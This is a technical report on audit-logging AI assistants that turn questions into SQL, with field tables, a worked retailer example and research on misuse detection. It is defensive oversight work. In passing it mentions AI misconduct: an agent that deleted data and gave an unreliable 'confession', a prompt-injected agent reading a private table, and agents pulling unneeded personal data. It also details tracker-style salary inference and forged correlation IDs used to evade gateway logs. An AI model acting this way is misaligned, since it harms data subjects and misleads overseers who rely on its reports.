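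According to VDE's summary, the late 2025 draft calls for logging during routine operation, automated monitoring, and human intervention. The record would include times, identifiers of the components involved, users' identities where privacy permits, and details of errors, including the failed operation, any retries, and any escalation. A log that follows this part of the draft would keep an assistant's failed queries as well as the one that worked. The draft does not require a specific format, but an annex provides a sample data structure. It limits long-term storage to logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes.

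ISO/IEC's standard on AI system logging does not appear to have been published yet. The draft circulated for comment, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), was open to a vote from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage, and the StandICT.eu catalogue still lists it as a final draft. Such catalogues can lag behind publication, so a company that wants to cite the standard in a contract should check its status with ISO first.

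The European companion, EN 18229-1, is further behind. BSI, the British standards body, issued *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) as a draft on 28 May. The European standard is intended for formal recognition under the AI Act. If it is recognised, providers that follow it could presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers.

### What the older rules do not name

| Rule | Who is bound | Fields required | Retention | Human approval required? |
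|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies; others by choice | Event type, time, place, source, outcome, identities | Set by the organisation | By two people, for actions the organisation selects |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Businesses that handle card data | User, event type, time, success or failure, origin, affected data or system | 12 months, latest 3 at hand | No |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US insurers, most health providers, their contractors | None listed | None stated for raw logs; 6 years for required documentation | No |
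| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 25 | Police and other law enforcement authorities in the EU | Six operations; for consultation and disclosure also reason, time and, where possible, user and recipient | None stated | No |
| UK Data Protection Act 2018, section 62 | UK law enforcement authorities and their processors | As in the directive, without the reason since August 2025 | None stated | No |
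| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Events relevant to risk and monitoring; a fixed list only for remote biometric identification | At least 6 months | Oversight for all; confirmation by two people for most biometric matches |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator adopts it | Times, components, errors, retries, user where privacy permits | Long-term only for legal or regulatory needs | No; it covers the logging of human interventions |

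The older rules all call for a record of who acted, when, and what kind of action it was, and most also call for whether it succeeded. None of them lists the question the user typed. NIST's query parameters show only what the database received, and the directive's justification shows only why somebody wanted the data. This gap mattered less when a person wrote the query, because they normally knew what it was for and could explain it. When a model writes the query, the analyst may never have seen the SQL, and without a record of her question, an investigator cannot tell whether she asked for the wrong thing or the model misunderstood her.

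The NIST, card, health and police rules also don't require a record of the model's version, though the ISO draft's component identifiers could hold it. Conventional software normally builds the same query from the same input until somebody changes the code, and companies track those changes. A hosted model can change when its supplier updates it, and the same question may then produce different SQL. If the Leeds count jumped from 1,284 to 2,900 in a month, the retailer would want to know whether customers had returned more orders or a new model had dropped the DISTINCT.

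The standards partly cover the policy decision. PCI DSS requires logs of invalid access attempts, and NIST suggests recording the access rules that the system invoked. But both suit systems that either allow or deny access. A query awaiting approval has neither succeeded nor failed, and a final entry of "success" does not show who approved it or which version of the SQL that person saw. The retailer could record every field in Requirement 10 and still be unable to establish whether anyone had looked at the deletion before it ran.

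## Which fields should a query record contain?

A query record should let someone who wasn't present reconstruct what happened, from the user's request to the answer the user received. The application, the gateway and the database each hold only part of this information, so the record needs several entries that share an identifier.

### Four moments, four entries

The oversight layer should write an entry when the model proposes a query, when the layer makes its policy decision, when the database has executed the query, and when the result reaches a recipient. Separate entries preserve a partial record if the system crashes midway, whereas a single entry at the end would be simpler but would be lost. Suppose the retailer's gateway fails while the database is emptying the customer table. The first two entries would still show the text of the deletion and the rule that allowed it, and investigators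 would know from the missing "executed" entry to check the database.

New entries should never overwrite old ones. For example, a deletion that waits for a person's approval gets a decision entry marked "hold", and later a second entry with that person's verdict.

Each entry also needs two identifiers, because one request can lead to several queries. Everything that follows from one message by the analyst shares a request ID, and each attempt by the model gets its own query ID. The request ID links a successful query to the failed attempts before it, and the query ID identifies which attempt a reviewer approved.

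| Entry | Field | Reviewer's question | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Person | Who asked? | Every query seems to come from the assistant |
| Proposed | Agent | Which software wrote the SQL? | AI queries look like the analyst's own work |
| Proposed | Original question | Does the SQL match the request? | Nobody can tell a bad request from a bad translation |
| Proposed | Stated purpose | Why did she want the data? | Investigators have no earlier reason to compare with a later one |
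| Proposed | Model, prompt and schema versions | What changed since last month? | A change in the software looks like a change in the business |
| Proposed | Exact SQL and parameters | What would the database do? | A missing DISTINCT or WHERE line stays hidden |
| Proposed and executed | Tables and columns | Did the query touch sensitive data? | Finding every read of home addresses means rereading all the SQL |
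| Decided | Decision, rule and policy version | Why did the query run, or not? | Nobody can tell a bad rule from a failure to apply a good one |
| Decided | Approver and time | Did a person agree before it ran? | Human approval looks the same as automatic permission |
| Executed | Start, end and error | Did it run, and when? | Failed attempts look like completed ones |
| Executed | Result size or affected rows | How much did it return or change? | Deleting 212 rows looks like deleting 2,000,000 |
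| Delivered | Destination of the result | Who or what received the data? | Nobody knows whether the data left the company |

The question, the versions and the full policy decision are the main additions to what existing logging rules require.

### The request and the proposed SQL

The record needs both the question and the SQL because the model has to turn vague phrases into exact values. In examples from Dave and colleagues, "last year" must become a date range and "John" must become the exact text stored in the database. If the retailer's analyst asks about "last month" on 6 October, a reviewer needs her question, the date she asked it and the date range in the SQL to confirm that the model chose September.

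A question may also depend on earlier messages. If the analyst follows the Leeds question with "And in York?", the new question can't be understood without the preceding messages, so the record needs a conversation ID that links to them. It should also identify any other text the model had read, such as table descriptions, sample rows and the results of earlier queries. The attacker's instructions in the Supabase demonstration were in text of this kind.

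Few users will give a purpose unless the software asks for one. The retailer could ask for a case number when somebody looks up a named customer and leave the field optional for simple counts. If the user leaves the field blank, the software should record "none given" so readers can tell it from a value the system lost.

The model name an application requests may not identify the exact version that replied. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names for the data that software reports about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has separate fields for the requested model, for example "gpt-4", and the model that produced the response, for example "gpt-4-0613". If a count suddenly doubles, the second name helps a reviewer check whether the model version changed.

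The prompt and the table descriptions need version numbers too. If somebody at the retailer changes the description of a date column from "date the customer requested the return" to "date the parcel arrived", the same model may start choosing a different column. Version numbers help to explain a query, but the record still needs a copy of the SQL. A model's output usually involves some randomness, so it can write different SQL for the same question even when no version has changed.

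Default settings often omit part of the SQL. Software can send a query with placeholders, such as `WHERE c.city = $1`, and supply "Leeds" separately as a parameter. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for SQL databases client operations* recommends collecting the text of such queries by default but leaves the parameter values optional. If the values are written directly into the query, as in the Leeds example, it recommends against collecting the text by default unless the software first removes sensitive data, for instance by blanking out every value. The reviewer would then see that the query filtered by a city and two dates, but not which ones.

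Leaving values out of logged queries by default protects privacy, because those values can include personal data. The sample log in Cockroach Labs' *Table-based SQL Audit Logging*, a guide to the company's database CockroachDB, includes an INSERT statement with an invented customer's name, address, phone number and email address. But an audit record without values can't show whether a query was correct. It is better to store the query's exact text and restrict who can read it. Databricks' *Query history system table reference* describes a log in which only account administrators and members of a designated group can see the SQL, while other readers see a redaction mark.

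A list of tables and columns makes the log searchable, but a list made before the query runs may be incomplete. *Open Source PostgreSQL Audit Logging*, the manual for pgAudit, an add-on for more detailed PostgreSQL logs, gives an example of a deliberately obscure command that builds the table name "important_table" from two fragments while it runs. Searching PostgreSQL's ordinary log for that name finds nothing, but pgAudit also logs the statement that the command produced, with the full table name. The "proposed" entry should therefore list the tables the oversight layer predicts the query will use, and the "executed" entry should list the tables the database reports. A difference between the lists deserves investigation.

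### Why the model's explanation is only a claim

An AI query system can ask the model to explain its SQL, and the explanation is worth recording. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* includes "decision rationale" in its standard fields for agent logs. However, the model also generates the explanation, and nobody has checked that it describes how the model arrived at the query.

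A model that explains a query afterwards works from the conversation and the finished SQL, much as an outsider would. It can give a plausible reason whether or not that reason affected the query, as the PocketOS agent may have done in its "confession". Reasoning written before the SQL may influence the query, but can still leave out what mattered most. After an attack like the one on Supabase, the model might explain that it read a private table "to resolve the support ticket". That would be true in a sense, but would omit that a stranger had asked for the table in text the model read.

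The retailer can still use the explanation, because parts of it can be checked against the SQL. If the model writes that it counted each customer once but the SQL has no DISTINCT, the query needs another look. If a reviewer relied on the explanation when she approved the query, the record should also preserve what she saw. A field name such as "model explanation" is safer than "reason", which a later reader could mistake for an established fact.

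Explanations can also repeat personal data from the prompt. AWS warns against leaving such data in logs of an agent's reasoning and recommends removing it before storage. This is reasonable for explanations, which are weak evidence anyway, but doing the same to the SQL would remove the values that a reviewer needs.

### Decision, execution and delivery

The "decided" entry should identify the rule applied and the policy version in force at the time, and the retailer has to keep the old versions. Otherwise an investigator in December would judge an October query by rules that did not exist in October.

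If the decision depends on a score, the entry also needs the score and the threshold. *Keeping AI-Powered BI Honest* (Shetty, 2026), a practitioner's account of piloting such a system, suggests having the model write five versions of a query and measuring how far they agree. If four of the five join the same tables, the score is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.85, the query goes to a reviewer. If the company later lowers the threshold to 0.75, an identical query runs unreviewed, and an auditor can tell why only from the saved score and thresholds.

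An approval entry needs the approver's name and the time of approval, which must be before execution starts. If no one reviewed the query, the entry should contain "none required" rather than be left empty.

A field called "rows" in the "executed" entry would be ambiguous, because it could count rows read, returned or written. The database may have read hundreds of thousands of rows to produce the single number for Leeds. Databricks has a separate field for each count. CockroachDB's samples include an entry for an insertion that searched a whole customer table to find one person. The entry gives a row count of 1, presumably because the statement added one row.

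The program may still be fetching the result after execution ends, and Databricks excludes this fetching from its end time. The "delivered" entry therefore needs its own time, and it should list every recipient. For the Leeds query, the recipients are the model and the analyst. In other cases they might include a spreadsheet or an email.

### The Leeds query, written out

This is the complete record for the retailer's query, with invented identifiers and times:

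```text
request ID  R-20261006-0093     query ID  R-20261006-0093-1
(both IDs appear on all four entries; times are UTC)

PROPOSED   6 October 2026, 09:14:07   written by: application
  person             staff-0417, analyst, company sign-in
  agent              sales-assistant 3.2
  conversation       C-5521, first message
  question           How many customers in Leeds returned an
                     order last month?
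  stated purpose     none given
  model requested    example-model
  model used         example-model-2026-08-15
  prompt version     41
  schema version     2026-09-28
  other text read    descriptions of customers and returns
  SQL                SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer_id)
                     FROM customers c
                     JOIN returns r ON r.customer_id = c.customer_id
                     WHERE c.city = 'Leeds'
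                       AND r.returned_on >= '2026-09-01'
                       AND r.returned_on < '2026-10-01';
  parameters         none; the values are in the SQL
  expected tables    customers (customer_id, city)
                     returns (customer_id, returned_on)
  model explanation  Counts each Leeds customer with a September
                     return once. [generated text, not verified]

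DECIDED    6 October 2026, 09:14:08   written by: gateway
  decision           allow
  rule               count-04: counts over permitted tables may
                     run without review
  policy version     17
  approver           none required

EXECUTED   6 October 2026, 09:14:09   written by: gateway
  database login     assistant_read (service account)
  database session   7f3a, statement 1
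  start              09:14:08.310
  end                09:14:08.940
  error              none
  tables reported    customers, returns
  result size        1 row, 1 column
  affected rows      0

DELIVERED  6 October 2026, 09:14:11   written by: application
  result sent to     model supplier (1 row)
  answer sent to     staff-0417, chat window
  answer             1,284 customers in Leeds returned an order
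                     in September 2026.
  other copies       none
```

A manager who doubts the figure can check it against this record. The dates in the SQL cover September, the query includes DISTINCT, and the answer describes what the query counted. If the analyst had wanted only customers whose refunds were complete, the manager could see from her question that she didn't ask for that. The record can't show whether the returns table was accurate.

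Most of these fields are easy to collect. The list of tables the database used is harder, because it comes from the database's own log and may arrive later. If it does, the retailer could add it as another entry under the same query ID.

### Refused queries and queries nobody reviewed

A refused query never reaches the database, so only the oversight layer's log can record it. For example, an employee might ask the assistant for a celebrity's home address, be refused by the gateway, and rephrase the request twice before the third version gets through. A log of successful queries would contain only one ordinary-looking read, while a full log would also contain her two refused requests from the preceding few minutes.

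*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proposes a design that records every refusal. Agents may only propose changes, and a separate controlling program accepts or declines each one. Every decision produces exactly one log entry, and the entry for a refusal identifies the rule that the proposal would have broken. The paper gives a mathematical proof of these properties, but Sterling cautions that real software has bugs and that the system will enforce even a badly written rule. The retailer could apply a simple version of this design by checking that every "proposed" entry has a matching decision.

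Queries that run without review need full entries too. Shetty recommends saving the question, the SQL and the score that let the query through, to separate human approval from what he calls "approved by silence". This is one practitioner's advice, based on a pilot that went badly, but a simple calculation supports it. Suppose the retailer's assistant writes 10,000 queries a month, and reviewers see 200 of them and reject 20. Those rejections don't show how many of the other 9,800 queries were wrong. If the retailer has logged those queries, it can check a random sample of 100. Three errors in the sample would suggest roughly 290 errors a month among the unreviewed queries, though with a wide margin of error.

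The main objection is the volume of data. pgAudit's documentation warns that its logs can become enormous. For example, during bulk insertions into a large table, the log may be many times the size of the data. Questions typed by people produce much less data. At 5 kilobytes a record, 10,000 queries a month would take up about 50 megabytes. The retailer can log everything the assistant does without logging every order that its website writes to the database.

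### How the entries lead back to a person

The user's identity has to come from the application's sign-in, because a user can type that she is the finance director and the model has no reliable way to check. After she signs in, the application should create the request ID and attach her staff number to it.

The database log usually doesn't show who asked the assistant for a query. Google Cloud's *Audit for PostgreSQL using pgAudit* gives a sample entry in which a user called "alice" reads a revenue table. If the assistant ran that query through a service account, the entry would show only the account's name, such as "assistant_read". An investigator could try to match the database log to the assistant's log by time and SQL text, but this fails when two analysts ask the same question at the same moment.

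A correlation ID, an identifier that every program passes on to the next, solves this. The request ID can serve the purpose, with the query number added to distinguish attempts. The gateway then has to get it into the database's log, and a comment in the SQL is the simplest way:

```sql
/* request=R-20261006-0093 query=1 */
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer_id) ...
```

The database ignores the comment when it runs the query, but a log that keeps the full text will normally keep the comment. An investigator can take the ID from the database's log entry, look it up in the gateway's log, and from there find the application's entry with the analyst's staff number. The gateway should remove any comments the model wrote before adding its own, or the model could supply a false ID. It should never put the analyst's question in the comment, because if the question contains the characters that end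 a comment, the database could run the rest of it as SQL. This method fails if a program between the gateway and the database strips comments or if the database's log omits the SQL.

A session variable is a value attached to a database connection. In PostgreSQL, the gateway can put the ID in the variable that holds the application's name, and administrators can have the database print that name at the start of each log line. CockroachDB's sample entries also include an application name, and Databricks lets software attach tags to a query and stores them in a separate column. Many systems reuse connections, so if the gateway doesn't reset the variable, the next person's query carries the analyst's ID. This is worse than having no ID because someone reading the log would blame the wrong person. The gateway must also refuse generated SQL that would change the variable.

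With a delegated login, the assistant connects with the analyst's own database rights. The database's log then records her name, and she can't use the assistant to read data that she couldn't read herself. Databricks has separate fields for the user who ran a statement and the user or service account whose rights it used. The retailer would need a database identity for every analyst, which takes more administration than a shared account. It would still need to tag the agent's queries, or they would look as if the analyst had written them.

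Some systems instead let a shared login switch to the analyst's role after connecting. In PostgreSQL, switching roles doesn't change the login's pgAudit settings. If the retailer turned on logging only for the analysts' roles, that setting would not apply to queries run through the shared login.

A delegated login is the best choice where the retailer can manage it, because it identifies the user and limits access. For other retailers, a comment containing the correlation ID is a good minimum. The comment is useful even with a delegated login, because it connects the query to the question.

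### Comparing the gateway's log with the database's

To find queries that bypassed the gateway, the retailer has to compare the gateway's log with the database's own. Suppose the gateway logged 412 executed queries on 6 October, while the database logged 415 statements under the assistant's login. Two of the three extra statements have no ID, and the third reuses another statement's ID. The first two probably came from a program that had the password and connected directly. The repeated ID could come from a retry, or someone may have copied a valid comment to make a direct query look legitimate. Each ID should therefore match exactly one execution, with the same SQL text and a plausible time.

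Network addresses can also help identify queries that bypassed the gateway. pgAudit Log To File, an add-on that writes pgAudit's entries to a separate file, stores the client's address and a session ID with each entry. If the assistant may reach the database only through the gateway, every entry for its login should show the gateway's address.

If the gateway executed a query that pgAudit didn't record, the database's logging may have a gap. The query may also have followed an error inside a transaction (a group of statements that succeed or fail together). After such an error, pgAudit stops recording the statements that follow, and they appear as errors in PostgreSQL's standard log. The retailer has to search both logs before it concludes that an entry is missing.

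Counting lines would produce false alarms, because a single statement can create several. pgAudit can write a separate entry for each table, so the Leeds query would produce two. In CockroachDB's samples, one insertion creates two entries for the customer table, one for a search and one for an automatic check that the customer exists. The comparison has to group lines by statement first. It also has to allow for delays, since Databricks' records typically take up to an hour to appear.

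The retailer should compare activity under every login, because someone who avoids the gateway may also avoid the assistant's account. Even then, pgAudit can't reliably audit superusers, the administrators with unlimited rights. The comparison would also miss a deletion made without SQL, like the one at PocketOS.

### What current products record

Most of these logs record either the conversation or what the database did. "Documented fields" in the table covers only the logs described below, and a company may hold more information elsewhere.

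| Log | Recorded by default | Optional or restricted | Missing from the documented fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| pgAudit | Nothing until switched on; then the type of command and the SQL | Parameters, row counts, table names for ordinary reads | Question, model, approver |
| CockroachDB table audit | Nothing until switched on for a table; then login, application, SQL, table and row count | Logging of each further table | Question, model, approver (none in the sample entries) |
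| Snowflake Cortex Analyst | User, question, generated SQL, tables, warnings | Reading the log requires special rights | Row counts, approver |
| Databricks query history | User, status, errors, rows read and returned, Genie identifier | SQL text | Question, approver |
| OpenTelemetry, database calls | Database, errors, SQL with placeholders | Parameter values, rows returned | User, affected rows, approver |
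| OpenTelemetry, AI calls | Model and, where available, conversation ID | Prompts, instructions and outputs | Policy decision, approver |

The retailer would have to change several pgAudit settings to get a useful record. The add-on logs no statements by default, and turning on reads and writes still leaves out parameters, row counts and the separate entries for each table. Its table-by-table mode, meant to keep logs small, doesn't cover TRUNCATE. If the retailer used that mode for the customer table, the log would include a DELETE that removed every row but not a TRUNCATE with the same effect.

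Snowflake's log for Cortex Analyst, its tool for turning questions into SQL, comes closest to the "proposed" entry. Snowflake's *CORTEX_ANALYST_REQUESTS_V view* lists the log's columns, which include the user, the latest question, the full request, the generated SQL and the tables it refers to. The "primary_role_name" column holds the role that created the description of the data, not the role of the person asking. The log includes the description's name but has no column for its version.

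Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API* describes a service that returns SQL for a question, so a query in its request log may never have run. The log has no column for the outcome of execution. Snowflake keeps a separate access history of the tables and columns that executed queries used. The request log has no documented column for an executed query's ID, so a customer may have to match its entries to the access history by user, time and SQL text unless the customer's own software adds a tag.

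A search by data description can also miss requests. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst administrator monitoring*, it doesn't find requests in which the application included the description itself. Those appear only in the account-wide log, which requires a special role to view.

Snowflake's agents, which can call Cortex Analyst as one of their tools, have fuller logs. According to *Cortex Agent 요청 모니터링*, the Korean edition of Snowflake's guide, the logs contain the conversation, the model's planning, the tools it used and the SQL it ran, with the inputs and outputs of each step. According to the English edition, *Monitor Cortex Agent requests*, some staff can see only details such as the model's name and the tools used until an administrator grants them access to the content.

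Databricks' query history has the opposite gap. It has detailed execution figures and identifies queries that came from Genie, the company's tool for asking questions in ordinary language, but it has no column for the question. When devyani_k asked in *Genie One*, a thread on Databricks' user forum, whether any system table linked questions to the resulting SQL and the tables it used, a Databricks employee replied that none did. Administrators can read questions and answers on a monitoring page, but for a complete record the employee advised retrieving each question with its generated query through Genie's API and saving both. The audit log described in Databricks' *Monitor Genie Agent usage with audit logs and alerts* records users' ratings and requests for review, with the submitter's email address.

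OpenTelemetry could link the AI call to the database call by giving both the same trace ID. Its conventions for databases are stable, while those for AI calls are still in development and may change. Both allow for sampling, in which a system keeps only some of its traces to save space. Sampling is suitable for measuring speed, but the retailer would have to turn it off for query records, because it might discard a query the retailer later needs.

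None of these logs has a documented field for the person who approved a query. A company that requires approval has to record the approver and the rule that sent the query to that person in its own application or gateway.

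## What does result size show, and how much of the result should be kept?

A query has several sizes, and they can differ enormously. Rows scanned are the rows the database reads to work out the answer, rows returned are those it sends back, and affected rows are those it changes or deletes. Bytes measure the volume of data sent back. The number of distinct people is the number of individuals whose records the answer draws on or the query changes. Five queries at the retailer, with invented figures, show how far these sizes can diverge:

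| Query | Rows scanned | Rows returned | Affected rows | Bytes returned | Distinct people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count Leeds customers with a September return | 460,000 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1,284 |
| List those customers' names and addresses | 460,000 | 1,284 | 0 | 100,000 | 1,284 |
| List one customer's returns | 14 | 14 | 0 | 700 | 1 |
| Join every customer's address into one long text | 2,000,000 | 1 | 0 | 100,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
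| Delete the dormant accounts | 2,000,000 | 0 | 212 | 0 | 212 |

PostgreSQL's `string_agg` function joins values from many rows into one string. A log that recorded only the number of rows returned would therefore show 1 for both the harmless Leeds count and a query that copied every address the retailer holds.

CockroachDB's audit log uses one row count for both reads and changes, but it also flags reads of a whole table. In Cockroach Labs' example, a query that selects every customer sets the flag and has a row count of 2, because the sample table has two customers. The flag would be the same for a table of two million customers, so it doesn't show the size of the result by itself.

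Databases don't normally report how many different people a result covers. For a list, the gateway can count the different customer numbers in the result. For a total or an average, it has to run a second query with the same conditions, which may double the work.

### What a large result can signal

A large result is a reason to read the question and the SQL, and possibly to hold the query for approval, but it isn't evidence of misuse by itself. If an analyst asks about September returns in Leeds and gets 300,000 rows, the model probably left out a filter or joined the tables on the wrong column. A result of that size could also mean an employee is copying the customer table before leaving for a competitor. But the marketing team's monthly mailing list may be just as large, and it is a legitimate use of the data.

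An agent can also fetch too much data without fetching more rows. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs one vital sign but also retrieves the patient's national ID and home address. The researchers tested ten agents on 1,182 invented cases, each of which the agent could complete with a narrow request. Every agent took in personal data that the task didn't need, in 6.77% to 51.95% of cases depending on the agent. The lowest rate was for a small model that completed only 54% of its tasks, and agents that completed more tasks generally took in more unneeded data. All ten models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

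Nobody had attacked these agents or asked them to pry. A request for two fields of a patient's record returns one row, and so does a request for every field, so the query log needs column names as well as row counts.

### Why a small result is not safe

A search for one celebrity's home address returns one row. Averages over a group seem safer, but two of them can reveal an individual's data. Suppose the retailer's finance department has 41 staff, and only one of them is head of tax. An employee asks the assistant for the department's average salary, and then for the average without the head of tax:

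```sql
SELECT AVG(salary) FROM staff
WHERE department = 'Finance';          -- 41 people: 50,000

SELECT AVG(salary) FROM staff
WHERE department = 'Finance'
  AND job_title <> 'Head of tax';      -- 40 people: 49,500
```

The 41 salaries add up to 41 × 50,000 = 2,050,000, and the other 40 add up to 40 × 49,500 = 1,980,000, so the head of tax earns the difference, 70,000. Each query returned one row with one number, and neither named her. If the assistant rounded averages to the nearest 100, the employee could still work out that she earns between 65,950 and 74,050.

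Refusing any statistic about fewer than, say, ten people would not block either of these queries. Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that such a minimum almost always fails. Their example is a database of 12 university staff that answers a query only if it matches between 2 and 10 people. The upper limit is needed because subtracting the total for everyone but one person from the total for everyone gives that person's figure.

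Dodd is the only woman among the computer science professors. Someone who knows this asks a database for the total salary of all the women, which is $90,000, and of all the women except computer science professors, which is $75,000. The database answers both queries because the groups, with five and four members, are large enough. The difference between the totals, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

This method needs a new pair of groups for each target. The paper's main result is a method, the general tracker, that uses the same condition against everyone. Call the smallest permitted group *k* and the number of records *n*. The questioner needs any condition T that matches between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* records. If C describes the target, then:

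```text
total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) - total(everyone)
```

The two groups on the right contain the target's record twice and every other record once, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the target's value. In the example, T can be "male", which matches 7 of the 12 staff. The total for men plus Dodd is $119,000, the total for women (who already include Dodd) is $90,000, and the total for everyone is $194,000. Adding the first two and subtracting the third again gives $15,000. The total for everyone also comes from permitted queries, one for the men and one for the women, so the whole calculation takes only a few queries.

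With a minimum of ten people, an attacker could use this method on the retailer's customer table with any condition that matches between 20 and 1,999,980 customers, such as living in Leeds. Denning and colleagues found that limits strict enough to block the general tracker make the database useless for statistics and may still allow other attacks. Their proof assumes exact answers and data that don't change between queries. Adding random noise to the answers weakens the attack but makes them unusable for a finance team that needs exact totals.

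### Adding up per person and over time

Permissions don't solve this problem, because they apply to one request at a time. *Secure Databases* (1979) points out that access controls have "no notion of a history of information already given out". The employee may be allowed to see each departmental average but not the salary she can calculate from two of them.

The same weakness helps someone who copies data slowly. An employee who retrieves 200 customers at a time, 50 times a day, has all two million after 200 working days, and no single result is large. Sallam argues in *Anomaly Detection Techniques for the Protection of Database Systems Against Insider Threats* that theft can consist of several steps, so detection has to follow each user's actions over time. At the retailer, that means adding up results by staff number. A total for the assistant's service account would mix this employee's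 results with everyone else's, and a total that restarted with each conversation would miss the slow copying.

Adding up the rows can overstate the number of people, though. A support worker who opens the same 30 accounts every day for 20 days receives 600 rows about 30 people, while the slow copier's 600 rows cover 600 people. To tell them apart, the retailer has to store the customer numbers each employee has already seen, or at least a coded version of them.

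Totals of this kind reveal bulk copying but not the salary calculation, which involved only 41 people. To detect that, the retailer would have to compare the groups behind successive queries and notice that two differ by one person. This check would still miss a questioner who finds Ann's salary by adding Ann and Ben's combined salary to Ann and Cal's, subtracting Ben and Cal's, and halving the answer, because each pair of those groups differs by two people. A thorough check needs the exact conditions of every query, which the counts don't contain.

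### Detecting misuse from the results

Two queries can look almost alike and return very different data. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Insider Attack Detection in Database Systems*, Mathew, Petropoulos and colleagues (2010) tested whether software detects misuse better from query results than from query text. They used a working PostgreSQL database for graduate admissions, with 20 tables and three groups of users: the chair, faculty and staff.

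Their program turned each result into a list of statistics. For a column of numbers, it calculated the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation. For a column of text, it counted the values and the distinct values. It then compared each new result with those of past queries. The rival method, from earlier research, used features of the SQL, such as the type of command and which tables and columns appeared in each part.

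The first test was whether the software could tell one group's queries from another's, as it would need to do to catch a staff member using the chair's account. Grouping similar results classified 92% to 99% of queries correctly, and the best text-based versions classified 88% to 96% correctly.

In a second, harder test, the researchers slightly altered ordinary queries, for example by changing AND to OR, so that the text stayed similar but the result changed. They tried two ways of spotting outliers, one that measured a result's overall distance from normal results and one that checked each statistic separately.

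| What the software examined | Altered queries caught | Normal queries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Query text, version that caught the most | 26.4% | 11.8% |
| Full result, overall distance | 83.9% | 10.5% |
| First 20 rows, overall distance | 12% | 3.9% |
| Full result, each statistic separately | 87% | 22.6% |
| First 20 rows, each statistic separately | 87% | 26% |
| First 5 rows, each statistic separately | 12.9% | 23.8% |
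| 5 random rows, each statistic separately | 64.5% | 20.4% |

The result-based methods caught far more of the altered queries, but their false alarms would overwhelm a small security team. If the retailer's assistant ran 10,000 queries a month and ten were malicious, a method with an 87% detection rate and a 22.6% false alarm rate would catch about nine of them and raise about 2,260 false alarms.

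The comparison is also somewhat unfair to query text. The text-based versions reduced each query to a list of features that didn't distinguish AND from OR, whereas a reviewer with the exact SQL could see the change. The researchers wrote the altered queries themselves, assumed the data stayed the same, and didn't look at patterns over time. Their statistics don't cover calculated columns such as counts and averages, which make up much of what people ask an AI assistant for. The study supports using results as an additional warning sign where queries return lists, but it doesn't support discarding the SQL.

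### Full result, sample, fingerprint or counts

The gateway needs only brief access to the result to calculate such statistics. What to store afterward is a separate decision, with four main options.

A full copy of the result is the strongest evidence of what the database sent, but it also duplicates customer data. For the second query in the table above, it would put 1,284 names and addresses into the log. *Auditing Compliance with a Hippocratic Database* (Agrawal, Bayardo and colleagues, 2004) gives two more objections to full copies: copying large results slows the database down, and the output doesn't always contain what the query disclosed. If someone asks for the addresses of all patients with diabetes, the result contains only addresses, but that person also learns each patient's diagnosis. Similarly, a stored average doesn't show whose figures went into it.

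A sample of, say, 20 rows shows a reviewer what sort of data left the database, but it is poor evidence of whether a particular person's data did. A random 20 of the 1,284 Leeds customers would include any given customer less than 2% of the time. Taking the first 20 rows is simpler for the gateway but can mislead, because many queries sort their results. In Mathew and colleagues' test, the overall-distance method did so badly on the first 20 rows because the results were sorted.

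A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from the data. The same data always produce the same code, and any change produces a different one. If a file of customers appears on the internet, the retailer can calculate the file's hash and look for it in the log. Removing one row or reordering the columns prevents a match, so a hash is better for confirming that two copies are identical than for tracing a leak. A hash takes up little space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which proposes including hashes in its audit records, assumes 512 bytes per event for illustration, or about half a megabyte for a run with a thousand events.

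Hashes of short results are easy to reverse. Anyone who sees the hash of the Leeds count can hash every number from 0 to 2,000,000 until one matches. A keyed hash prevents this because calculating it requires a secret key, which the retailer would store separately from the log.

Counts and column names expose the least. The column list should cover every column the query used, including those in its conditions and joins. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* gives the example of a finance department that identifies 12,400 high-value customers partly from their income. The list contains no income figures, so an assistant might pass it to the marketing department, which has no right to see income. In the paper's experiments, such leaks stopped only once the record covered 75% to 90% of the tables and columns behind each result. A column list with large gaps would therefore give false reassurance.

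### Rebuilding a result later

The retailer doesn't need to store a result it can recreate. Agrawal and colleagues built a system that logs each query's text, time, user and purpose, and saves every change to the tables in separate history tables. An auditor can then reconstruct a table as it stood at any past moment.

Suppose a customer complains in December that a stranger learned her address in October. An auditor would describe the data in question with a command much like SQL:

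```text
during 2026-10-01 to 2026-10-31
audit address
from customers
where customer_id = 48113
```

The system first discards logged queries that ran outside October, never used the address column, or had conditions that exclude this customer. For each remaining query, it rebuilds the customer table as it was when the query ran. It then checks whether the query used her row, meaning that the result would have been different without it. Removing her row wouldn't change an average if her figure happened to equal it, so the system treats every row that went into an average as used. The auditor gets a list of the October queries that used her address, including any that used it only in a condition.

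Keeping the history mainly slows changes to the data. On a test table of 100,000 rows, updating every row took 5.2 minutes without the history and about ten times as long with it. Changing a single row took 3 to 3.7 times as long. Reads required no extra work beyond logging their text. The computer dates from the early 2000s, so the ratios are more informative than the minutes. The history of the retailer's customer table would grow by a row with every visit, because the table holds the date on which each customer last used the account. Leaving that column out of the history would save space, but an auditor could then no longer work out which accounts the dormant-account deletion should have removed.

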